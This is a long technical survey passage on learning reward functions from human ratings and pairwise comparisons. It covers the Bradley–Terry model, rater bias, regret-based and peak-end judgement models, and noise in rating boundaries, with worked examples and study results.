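According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), comparisons are also popular because researchers assume that people find them easier than absolute scores. That assumption looks doubtful, since Kreutzer and colleagues' raters found comparing only slightly easier than rating, and participants in the RbRL study found it more demanding.

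### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two clips, it gives the probability that a rater prefers the first as

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{G^*(\tau_i) - G^*(\tau_j)}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ and $s$ are the logistic curve and noise scale from the cumulative model. With $s = 10$, a rater prefers clip D (hidden return 70) to clip C (55) 82% of the time, and prefers it to clip A (20) more than 99% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. There are no class boundaries to fit, and none that could move. (Differences in taste remain. If two people have different reward functions, they can disagree about C and D however the designers ask.)

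The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so adding 1,000 to every return changes no probability. For this reason, *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) has to centre the scores before estimating them. Comparisons also can't show that both clips are bad, because a robot that falls over after one second may beat one that falls over at once by as much as an excellent run beats a good one.

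When Wang and colleagues collected the HelpSteer2-Preference data, they offered annotators six grades of preference and the answer "Neither response is valid", for pairs so poor that choosing a winner would be pointless. That answer is an absolute rating in a comparison form. They left those answers out of the dataset.

Comparisons can also be wasteful. Goldberger and Rudi point out that if the two clips are the worst in the pool, even a very clear answer does little to identify the best ones. Nobody knows which pairs to avoid until somebody has judged the pool.

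### What ratings from different people can still reveal

Wang and Shah accept that each rater may distort the scale arbitrarily, but they argue that a rater's scores are still useful for more than their order.

Their simplest case has two items and two raters. Rater $j$ has an unknown, strictly increasing function $f_j$, and gives an item of value $x$ the score $f_j(x)$. A coin toss decides who scores which item. Since each rater scores only one item, a method that uses only the order of each rater's scores has to guess, and picks the better item half the time. The question is whether a rule that uses the scores themselves can do better for every pair of functions, including pairs an adversary picks to defeat it.

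No fixed rule can beat guessing against every pair of raters the adversary might pick. Suppose the rule is to choose the item with the higher score. If one rater's scores are always above the other's, the rule always chooses the item given to the generous rater, which is the better item half the time. Any other fixed rule must sometimes choose the item with the lower score. The adversary can then pick two raters who use identical scales and would give those scores. The rule is wrong for at least one of the two equally likely assignments, so it does no better than guessing.

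A rule that uses chance does succeed. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two scores, and $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Wang and Shah suggest $w(d) = d/(1+d)$. When the gap is small the rule is close to a coin toss, and when it is large the rule nearly always trusts the scores.

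Suppose two raters each score one of two clips, C and D, out of 10, with decimals. The strict rater divides the hidden return by 10, which would give C 5.5 and D 7. The lenient rater adds 3 points to that, which would give C 8.5 and D 10. If the lenient rater gets D, then D leads by 4.5 points and the rule chooses it 91% of the time. If the lenient rater gets C, then C leads by 1.5 points and the rule chooses D only 20% of the time. If both assignments are equally likely, the rule correctly chooses D 55% of the time, whereas choosing the higher score is right half the time.

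The proof generalises this example. Write $f_L$ and $f_S$ for the lenient and strict raters' functions. D's lead when the lenient rater scores it is $f_L(D) - f_S(C)$. C's lead after a swap is $f_L(C) - f_S(D)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\big[f_L(D) - f_L(C)\big] + \big[f_S(D) - f_S(C)\big]$$

Both brackets are positive because each rater would score D above C, so the better clip's lead in the favourable assignment is always larger than its deficit in the unfavourable one. The rule favours the higher-scored clip more strongly when the lead is larger, so it gains more accuracy from the first assignment than it loses from the second. Wang and Shah show that this still works when the scores contain independent random noise.

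The guaranteed advantage can be very small, though. If the same two raters score out of 100 and the designer keeps the same $w$, the gaps become 45 and 15, the rule relies on both almost completely, and its success rate falls to 51%.

### The same rule with three classes

Rating classes are coarser than decimal scores. The original two raters have boundaries at 15 and 50 (lenient) and at 50 and 80 (strict). Here is what the rule does with their labels, again with $w(d) = d/(1+d)$:

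| Pair | Who labels D | Label for D | Label for the other clip | Chance of choosing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | Lenient rater | 2 | 0 | 5/6 |
| B and D | Strict rater | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C and D | Lenient rater | 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| C and D | Strict rater | 1 | 2 | 1/4 |

The average is 2/3 for B and D, which is better than guessing, and exactly 1/2 for C and D. Each rater puts C and D in the same class, so both brackets in the proof are zero and the gains cancel the losses.

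Wang and Shah mention that on discrete scales their guarantee can weaken from "always better than guessing" to "never worse". The proof shows that the rule beats guessing exactly when at least one of the two raters would put the clips in different classes.

Never being worse than guessing is a weak guarantee, since choosing the higher label and tossing a coin for ties also meets it. For B and D, that simple rule is right 3/4 of the time, more often than the randomised rule. The randomised rule still beats guessing when one rater's labels are always above the other's, but it is less accurate than the simple rule whenever the scales match. In a simulation where both raters reported the true values, the randomised rule was right only a little over 60% of the time, while choosing the higher score would have been right every time. With one biased rater, the randomised rule was right about 55%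 of the time and choosing the higher score 50%.

More raters don't automatically solve the problem. Wang and Shah prove that neither the mean nor the median score is guaranteed to beat guessing, however many raters there are. For example, suppose the items have values between 0 and 1, and four raters add 0, 1, 2 and 6 points to these values. Whichever item the fourth rater scores will have the higher average. Wang and Shah instead pair the raters at random, apply the randomised rule to each pair, and take a majority vote.

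This is less worrying for a scale with a few classes. A rater who separates two clips must put them at least one class apart, and no rater can add more than a few points. If raters get clips at random and a steady share of them separate the two, the average ratings will be in the right order once there are enough raters.

Random assignment matters here because if the strict rater always gets D and the lenient one always gets C, the randomised rule is right only a quarter of the time. Wang and Shah also had careful reviewers in mind, such as those who assess conference papers. They warn that hurried crowd workers may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

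The theorem refutes the claim that scores from different people are worthless without a model of how those people differ. It is a weaker argument against the practical advice to collect comparisons, because under the same assumptions a single rater who sees C and D together identifies the better clip every time, while separate ratings of C and D leave the designer unsure which is better.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

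All of this assumes that a person who rates and a person who compares are judging the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of this assumption with language models. Thirteen crowd workers rated responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers pooled three workers' answers for each item and converted the ratings into an order. They also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, do both tasks for 42,000 pairs.

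| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but the comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Unequal ratings, but the comparison is "equal" | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. (The introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but the tables reverse these figures.) Most of these disagreements are compatible with the idea that ratings give an exact order. Strict class separation allows two responses in the same class to differ in quality, so equal ratings can accompany a clear preference. Unequal ratings can also accompany an "equal" comparison, because two responses can lie just on either side of a class boundary and be too close to tell apart.

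Only the last row contains real contradictions. They make up 14.2% of the human pairs, which is far below 60% but still a lot. Among pairs where both the ratings and the comparison had a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time.

These reversals don't prove that any one person breaks strict separation, because different people did the rating and the comparing. People also disagree when they all do the same task. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side answered "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring ratings against comparisons the same way gives 63.1%. Much of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of feedback may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people. However, the second figure compares two sets of pooled answers, which should agree more than one worker does with a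 group, so the format may still have a real effect.

GPT-3.5's results are cleaner in this respect because the same model did both tasks. Its reversals were rarer overall, but only because it marked so many pairs as equal. Among pairs where both tasks produced a winner, the two winners differed 38% of the time.

Some of the human explanations suggest that people look for different things when comparing responses than when rating them separately. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling". The first response was short but had no blank. The second was a rambling story that broke several of the rules and gave away the answer. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, and one of them called the first response "kind of boring in comparison". Those who rated the responses separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the story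 2, 1 and 2. The ratings seem more reliable here if the aim is to follow instructions.

Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate both responses side by side on the 7-point scale. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of labels were numbers, so using numbers can't explain the conflict. Either seeing the responses together changes what people notice, or individual judgements are noisy enough to produce this much disagreement.

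### Testing models with the same kind of feedback

The choice of feedback also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Judges then compared the chosen response with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

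When people judged by comparing, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the system trained on ratings won 39.2%, and the system trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the system trained on ratings gained 5 points over plain Alpaca and the system trained on comparisons gained 4.3. Each kind of feedback favoured the system trained on it, but the 0.7-point gap when people judged by rating is much too small to mean anything with 553 prompts.

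The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In one version, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons first, so that both reward models used the same loss. The model trained on original comparisons led 47.3% to 45% when GPT-3.5 judged by comparison, and trailed 42% to 46% when it judged by rating. This suggests that the difference comes from the labels, not the training method. It also means that a test based on comparisons isn't a neutral way to decide whether comparisons are better.

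### The same people, the same items

When the same people rate and compare responses, the conflict between ratings and preferences can't be due to different people doing the two tasks. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, where annotators did both, ratings and preferences agreed much more than in Bansal's data. Preferences closely tracked the difference in ratings, and 93.4% of strong preferences came with a rating gap of 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale.

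That is encouraging for ratings, but the annotators saw both responses while rating them and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. Before filtering, agreement on the preferences was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the rating and comparison tasks further apart. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They rated every painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared pairs, producing 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

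The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Part of this gap arises because each painting's position in an expert's ranking is based on about 24 judgements for comparisons but only one for ratings. A fairer test converts the ratings into winners and ties for the same pairs. Agreement was still higher for comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.373 against 0.306. The experts had already seen every painting once before they compared them, which may have helped them agree.

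The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they had reference paintings to show what each score meant. Average scores ranged from 2.30 for the harshest expert to 3.65 for the most generous. But the experts also differed when comparing paintings. They chose the painting marked A between 52.8% and 70% of the time, when random placement should give about half. Some never called a tie, while one did so for about a quarter of the pairs.

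The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings about 7. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings took about a fifth as long and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with their own panel's. This contrast slightly favors the ratings, because three experts are most of a panel of five. A designer with a fixed budget may get better results by adding raters than by collecting more comparisons.

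*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found that comparisons were faster as well as more consistent than ratings. Eight people judged how well captions matched images. Two people gave the same answer to a comparison 95% of the time, while their ratings correlated at only 0.65. However, there were just ten questions per task, and the captions in the comparisons were mostly two or more points apart on a five-point scale. Nearly anyone would agree about pairs that far apart, so a better test would compare captions with closer ratings.

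Minni and colleagues also turned the average ratings in a larger dataset into comparisons. A model trained on these comparisons ranked new captions almost as well as one trained on the ratings, with rank correlations of 0.880 and 0.887. Discarding the numbers therefore made little difference to ranking, though these comparisons were as reliable as an average of several people's ratings.

### Using both

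Several recent projects fit one hidden score to both ratings and comparisons instead of choosing between them. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) presents a general model of this kind. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) does something similar for the quality of compressed videos, only some of which have ratings.

Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, and used the ratings on which experts agreed most to set the scale. They tried two methods of turning comparisons into scores. With the ratings as anchors, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale. Without the anchors, they differed by 0.282, so the scale depended partly on the method when only comparisons were used.

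Goldberger and Rudi propose shifting over time from low-effort thumbs-up ratings, which separate the promising items from the rest, to comparisons, which sort the promising ones. This worked well in simulations, though the simulated evaluators differed in harshness only when the model included such differences. The plan has some appeal for reward learning, because early clips are mostly bad in obvious ways and later ones are often hard to tell apart.

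Comparisons can still conflict with the return they are meant to track. In a robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated behaviour, with each clip's return under the task's built-in reward shown above it. For one kind of pair, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, apparently because the higher-scoring behaviour looked clumsy or indirect.

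## The view that ratings do not follow a sum of rewards

The volunteers who preferred the robot clip with the lower return may have been adding up a reward function of their own, one that included something the built-in reward left out, such as graceful movement. Or people may not judge behaviour by adding up rewards at all. In that case, even a careful rater with perfectly steady class boundaries would be sorting clips by some other quantity, and could put clips with lower returns in higher classes.

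### Judging the decisions

A robot that starts in trouble and gets out of it may collect little reward while doing everything right. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest total reward that an agent could still collect from state $s$ onwards. For a clip that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_T$ and involves no chance or discounting,

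$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r^*(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

The sum in the middle is the clip's return. Regret also depends on how promising the situation was at the start and end. Regret is 0 if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination. It loses 1 point for each move on smooth road and 2 points for each move on brick. In clip E, the van starts far away on brick and takes the best route. In clip F, it starts close to the destination on smooth road and drives the wrong way. Both clips last three moves.

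| Clip | Best possible total at the start | Return of the clip | Best possible total at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: bad start, good moves | 30 | −6 | 36 | 0 |
| F: good start, bad moves | 45 | −3 | 42 | 6 |

F has the higher return, but its driver has wasted three moves and needs three more to get back. A rater who calls a clip "good" when its regret is below 3 will always rate E above F. The labels therefore break strict class separation even though the rater's boundary is fixed.

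Regret is a sum over steps, since each action adds its own shortfall. R4 or RbRL could therefore fit these labels, but the step scores they learned would not be rewards. The best action in any state would score 0 and every other action would score less, so an agent that maximised these scores would always choose the best action, as the designers wanted. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when such scores are treated as rewards. As before, clips of equal length do not determine the zero point. If the best action scored +1 instead of 0, the van could score more by driving around forever than by arriving.

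Judgements of decisions can even be more informative than judgements of return, because the order of returns can't show whether a gamble is worth taking. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The order of the returns is the same whether the prize is 11 or 9. A rater who judged decisions by their regret would reveal the right choice, because regret compares expected totals when chance is involved. With a prize of 11, the risky clips have a regret of 0, whether they show a win or a loss, and the safe clip has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, the risky clips have a regret of 0.5 and the safe clip has a regret of 0.

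### Evidence from a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips of a van on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants first learned the rewards and drove the van themselves. They could earn $50 for reaching the destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid a little for each ordinary move. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

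Regret predicted the choices better than return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. At these losses, the typical probability given to a person's actual answer is about 57% for regret, 54% for return and 50% for guessing. The advantage is real, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because the loss includes answers of "same", on which no model can get a low loss. A more direct test used only pairs with the same difference in return. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

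Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the comparisons. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, assuming that they reflected regret led to a near-optimal policy more often than assuming that they reflected return. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to one. The test favored the return assumption, because the researchers had collected some of the data solely to help the return-based model, which did worse than random driving without it.

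All of this evidence comes from comparisons, but it is reasonable to infer that people also rate single clips by regret, because someone who has to call a clip "good" or "bad" may well ask whether the agent behaved sensibly. If so, the problem could be worse for ratings, since a designer can choose to compare clips with the same starting state, whereas a rating scale puts clips with easy and difficult starts in the same classes. However, a rater can only judge regret by knowing roughly what the best action would have been, which is easier for a van on a map than for the joints of a simulated robot. Researchers who simulate raters have not generally used regret to generate ratings. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, generates ratings in five classes from a clip's return, and uses regret only to simulate a person who stops the agent.

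The regret and return models rank clips the same way if the environment is deterministic and the clips are whole episodes that start in the same state. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore simulates comparisons of whole trajectories with the same start and end, rather than short clips. The RbRL study used clips of one or two seconds, for which the two rankings may differ.

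### Peaks and endings

Under the regret model, a judgement is still a sum over steps, but psychologists have found that people's overall judgements of an experience often aren't sums.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. Of the 32 students, 22 chose to repeat the long trial, as did 24 of 37 in a replication. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, so anyone adding up pain would have chosen the short one.

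The explanation is that people remember the worst and last moments of an experience and mostly ignore how long it lasted. Of the 21 students who felt clearly better by the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, which the same paper describes, is closer to rating clips because the participants judged someone else's experience. They saw a discomfort score for every five minutes of an episode and judged the episode as a whole. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15). Its average of the peak and the end is lower (6 versus 8). That average explained 94% of the variance in people's judgements, and adding duration explained only 3 percentage points more. When doctors and nurses judged how much discomfort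 patients had felt during a colonoscopy, their judgements also depended on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to the length of the procedure, which varied from 4 to 69 minutes.

Reward-learning clips are usually the same length, so neglect of duration doesn't distort their ratings, but emphasis on peaks and endings still can. Suppose one clip has step rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 5, and another has 1, 1, 9 and 7. The first has the higher return, 20 against 18, but a rater who averages the peak and the end gives the first a 5 and the second an 8. A robot that stumbles and then finishes with an excellent hop could get a better rating than one that hops steadily throughout.

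*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) raises this concern about people who watch clips as videos. Its interface partly addresses the problem by looping the videos and setting no time limit. The paper also warns that people may judge what an agent seemed about to do, or nearly did, instead of what it did.

It isn't clear how far findings about pain apply to a two-second robot clip, which a viewer can take in all at once. Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that only the peak and the end ever matter. They also call the students' choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the warming water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. If the choice is a mistake, people may still have an additive hidden return but misreport it in their overall judgements.

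### Reward models with a memory

However, some sensible judgements aren't sums of independent rewards. For example, reaching a treasure chest is worth something only if the agent has already picked up the key. If the state records the agent's position but not whether it has the key, no reward function of state and action can describe this.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a memory, $h$, which each step updates:

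$$G^*(\tau) = \sum_t r^*(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The memory can represent a fact about the world that the state leaves out, such as the key, or something in the rater's mind, such as a mood affected by earlier events. The researchers used a recurrent neural network to learn the reward function, the memory and the update rule $\delta$ together from only the total return of each trajectory.

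They tested the method on five tasks. In the key task, a model without memory predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for their preferred model. They also gave the agent the learned memory as part of its state. Agents without that information did badly even when they had the true reward. In two of the tasks, agents trained with the learned reward and memory outperformed agents trained with the true ones. A program provided all the labels, which were exact returns rather than rating classes. The experiments therefore show that a learner can recover such a memory, but not that people's ratings depend on one.

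Any judgement can be written as a sum over steps if the memory is rich enough. Suppose the judgement is the average of the worst discomfort so far and the latest one. If the memory holds both values, each step's contribution can be the change in the overall judgement. For the series 2, 5, 8, 4, the running judgements are 2, 5, 8 and 6, so the steps contribute 2, 3, 3 and −2, which add up to 6. The assumption that ratings follow a sum therefore has little content unless the sum can use only information in the agent's state.

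This also means that restoring additivity doesn't settle what to optimise. The labels alone don't show whether the memory records a key, in which case the agent should certainly have that memory, or a rater's bias towards endings. In the second case, an agent trained on the result will learn to save its best behaviour for last.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) drops the step-by-step sum of rewards. A person gives each whole episode a score from 0 to $K-1$, and the probability of each score depends on features of the entire trajectory. Each score has its own set of weights, so the model needs neither class boundaries nor an order. The order matters only when the algorithm maximises the average score, which treats the labels as evenly spaced numbers. Elahi and colleagues prove that the algorithm's average shortfall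 from the best policy shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate, assuming that the effect of actions on the state is known. The best policy may need a memory of the whole episode, and searching for such policies quickly becomes impractical, so they propose restricting the search to policies without memory. They tested the approach only in simulated grid worlds.

### Weights that change from clip to clip

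A rater may also care about several qualities and weigh them differently at different times. For example, a rater might score two clips of a walking robot on speed and smoothness, and call a clip "good" if the weighted average of its two scores is at least 6.

| Clip | Speed | Smoothness | Average with 70% weight on speed | Average with 40% weight on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
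| Smooth | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

Only the fast clip is good under the first weighting, and only the smooth clip is good under the second. The boundary is 6 in both cases, so the change in weighting is a different problem from standards that rise as the agent improves.

If a rater's weights change between clips, a clip that is better in every way can get the lower rating. Suppose one clip scores 9 for speed and 5 for smoothness, and another scores 8 and 4. If the rater puts 20% of the weight on speed for the first clip and 80% for the second, their weighted averages are 5.8 and 7.2, and only the worse clip is rated "good". A rater who compared them side by side, with any single weighting, would choose the better one. Comparisons don't help with the fast clip and the smooth clip, though, because the winner there depends on the weighting.

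Sometimes the weights change for a good reason. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot whose distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The person's preference for safety is the same in both situations, so one reward function covers both if the state includes the stove's temperature. The paper's method learns how context affects each quality by asking about that quality alone, for instance in which of two scenes the robot better keeps its distance from the stove. In simulations, it reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many questions about overall preference. In a study with 12 people, participants taught the robot their own contextual preferences.

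That solution works only if the state includes the cause of the change. If a rater pays more attention to safety because the *previous* clip ended in a crash, the cause isn't in the current clip. When such changes are unrelated to the clips being rated, the underlying scores average out to those for a typical weighting. But collecting more ratings of the same kind won't remove the error if the changes are related to the clips, for example because crashes are common early in training.

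### Bringing raters closer to the model

Designers can try to make people's judgements fit a preference model rather than change the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught everyone the same rewards, then pushed some people to judge by return and others by regret. The table shows whether these people's comparisons fitted the intended model better than a control group's did.

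| Method | Towards return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's return or regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it, then switch to a different game | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the question | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Displaying the numbers isn't practical, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Changing the question is much easier. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The groups were small, with 9 or 10 people in each, except in the first experiment, which had about 40.

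Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game the untrained people already fitted the regret model better than the people trained on return fitted the return model. This supports the original claim that people naturally tend to judge decisions.

A model that fits people's judgements better doesn't guarantee a better reward function. People who had learned to judge by return within the same game gave comparisons that fitted the return model better than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from those comparisons led to good policies less often. The researchers attribute this to information about the reward that judgements of return leave out.

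These were also comparisons, so nobody knows whether the same methods would work on ratings. The wording of a rating scale probably matters at least as much. "How well did the robot do?" could refer to the outcome or to the robot's decisions, and a designer who intends to fit a sum of rewards should tell raters which one to judge.

### When ratings disagree with the simulator

When ratings don't match the simulator's built-in return, as in R4's pilot study, the raters may still be consistent about something else, such as regret. Knox and colleagues give an example of two clips that both have a return of −2. One consists entirely of good moves and has a regret of 0, while the other consists entirely of bad moves and has a regret of 4. A rater who consistently judged the decisions would always label these clips differently, but the labels would look random when plotted against return. Kharyal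 and colleagues found that people often gave different ratings to clips with similar simulator returns, and they interpret this as a sign of preferences that the built-in reward doesn't capture.

Experiments by Early and colleagues show that the wrong model can produce large errors even when the labels contain no noise. On nearly every measure in the four navigation tasks, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their model with memory did as badly as the memoryless one did with perfect labels. Someone with only the memoryless model could easily have blamed the rater for its errors.

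Averaging repeated ratings removes noise, but not a rater's consistent reliance on regret or on how a clip ends. A designer can test for this reliance by showing raters clips with the same return but different starting positions, or the same events in a different order.

Even the conflicting feedback on near-identical stretches of play in *Pref-GUIDE* does not quite prove that people were inconsistent. The matched stretches were at least 100 time steps apart, and one of the three games was a search for treasure. In that game, walking down a corridor is useful only the first time, so a consistent person could praise one stretch and criticise the other.

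## Does one rater keep the same boundaries over time?

A rater who judges clips strictly by hidden return can still label the same clip differently on two viewings if the level that counts as "good" moves between them. This movement is fairly harmless when it is unrelated to the quality of the clip being rated, because it averages out over many labels. When it is related to quality, it puts clips in the wrong order however many labels the designers collect.

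### Boundaries that jitter

Suppose the boundary $b_k$ lands in a slightly different place each time the rater labels a clip, and its position has nothing to do with which clip it is. The clip reaches class $k$ or above exactly when the boundary lies at or below its hidden return, so

$$P(c(\tau) \ge k) = P(b_k \le G^*(\tau))$$

The right-hand side is the share of possible boundary positions that lie at or below the clip's return. Raising the return can't remove any positions from that share, so the probability never falls as hidden return rises. This property is called stochastic monotonicity.

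For example, suppose the boundary for "good" follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The last column gives the chance that two independent labels for the same clip disagree.

| Clip | Hidden return | Chance of "good" | Chance that two labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2% | 4% |
| B | 40 | 25% | 38% |
| C | 55 | 63% | 47% |
| D | 70 | 91% | 17% |

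Strict separation fails, as it did when the lenient rater's boundary varied, because about 9% of the time B gets a "good" and C doesn't. But the average ratings over many labels are in the right order.

The formula still applies if the boundary drifts steadily rather than at random, as long as the designers shuffle the clips. A tired rater might raise the boundary from 40 to 60 over an hour, but after shuffling, a good clip is no more likely than a bad one to come up late in that hour.

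### Boundaries that follow the agent

Suppose the rater watches an agent learn, and the return a clip needs to be rated "good" rises from 50 to 80 as the agent improves. An early clip with a return of 60 is rated "good", and a later clip with a return of 70 is not. At any one moment the rater orders clips correctly, but the pooled labels violate strict separation and stochastic monotonicity, and even the mean ratings are in the wrong order. Collecting a hundred labels for each clip at those two times would only make the wrong order look more certain.

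The damage is limited to clips between the old boundary and the new one. Every early clip worth between 50 and 80 ranks above every late clip in that range, while clips below 50 or above 80 keep their labels. A drift from 50 to 55 would do little harm unless many clips fell in that narrow band. (Drift can also hide progress. If the boundary rises as fast as the agent's returns, the share of "good" labels stays the same throughout training.)

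Metz and colleagues allow for this in their framework, where feedback depends on the state of the person (such as exhaustion), the interface and the agent. Most reward models leave that state out.

### How much do boundaries jitter?

Psychologists have a model in which both the impression and the boundary vary, called the law of categorical judgment, which Warren Torgerson set out in 1958. For a single boundary with mean $\bar b_k$, it gives

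$$P(c(\tau) \ge k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{G^*(\tau) - \bar b_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $\sigma_\tau$ is the spread of the rater's impressions of the clip, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the boundary. Only the sum of the two variances matters, so the two kinds of noise again look the same at a single boundary.

The distinction still matters, because only noise in the rater's impressions can change the order of the clips' average ratings. Boundary noise is the same for every clip, but impressions may vary more for clips that are harder to judge. Suppose a hectic clip is worth 20 and its impressions have a spread of 30, while a calm clip is worth 30 and its impressions have a spread of 10. With a fixed boundary at 50, the rater calls the hectic clip "good" 16% of the time and the calm one 2% of the time, so the worse clip has the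 higher average rating.

Torgerson's law can also produce negative probabilities, a flaw that Rosner and Kochanski (2009) pointed out and fixed in *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)*. Suppose the lower boundary has a mean of 40 and a spread of 20, the upper one has a mean of 50 and a spread of 5, and the impression has no noise. A clip worth 60 then has an 84% chance of clearing the lower boundary and a 98% chance of clearing the upper one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the middle class a probability of about −14%. This happens because the old formula ignores that boundaries that move independently sometimes swap places.

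The argument about jitter still holds when boundaries swap order. For instance, if the rater gives each clip the highest class whose boundary it clears, a clip with a higher return clears every boundary that a clip with a lower return does.

With several boundaries and many clips, the corrected law can in principle separate the two kinds of noise, but a scale of "bad", "neutral" and "good" has too few classes. *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks* (Cabrera, Lu and Dosher, 2015) shows why by counting the unknowns. With three classes, each new clip adds two label frequencies but also two unknowns, its position and its spread, so there are always two more unknowns than frequencies, however many clips the rater sees.

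Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009) got around this with a memory experiment in *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*. Nineteen students studied 210 words, then saw sets of one, two or four words that were either all studied or all new. They rated on a six-point scale how sure they were that they had studied the words in each set. Averaging over four words halves the noise in a student's impression of the set, but the student applies the boundaries only once per set, so boundary noise stays the same. Without boundary noise, accuracy should double from one word to four.

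A standard index rose from 0.64 to 1.10, short of the 1.28 that doubling would give. A model with boundary noise fitted best for more than 80% of the students. However, the index would also fall short of doubling if people paid less attention to some of the four words.

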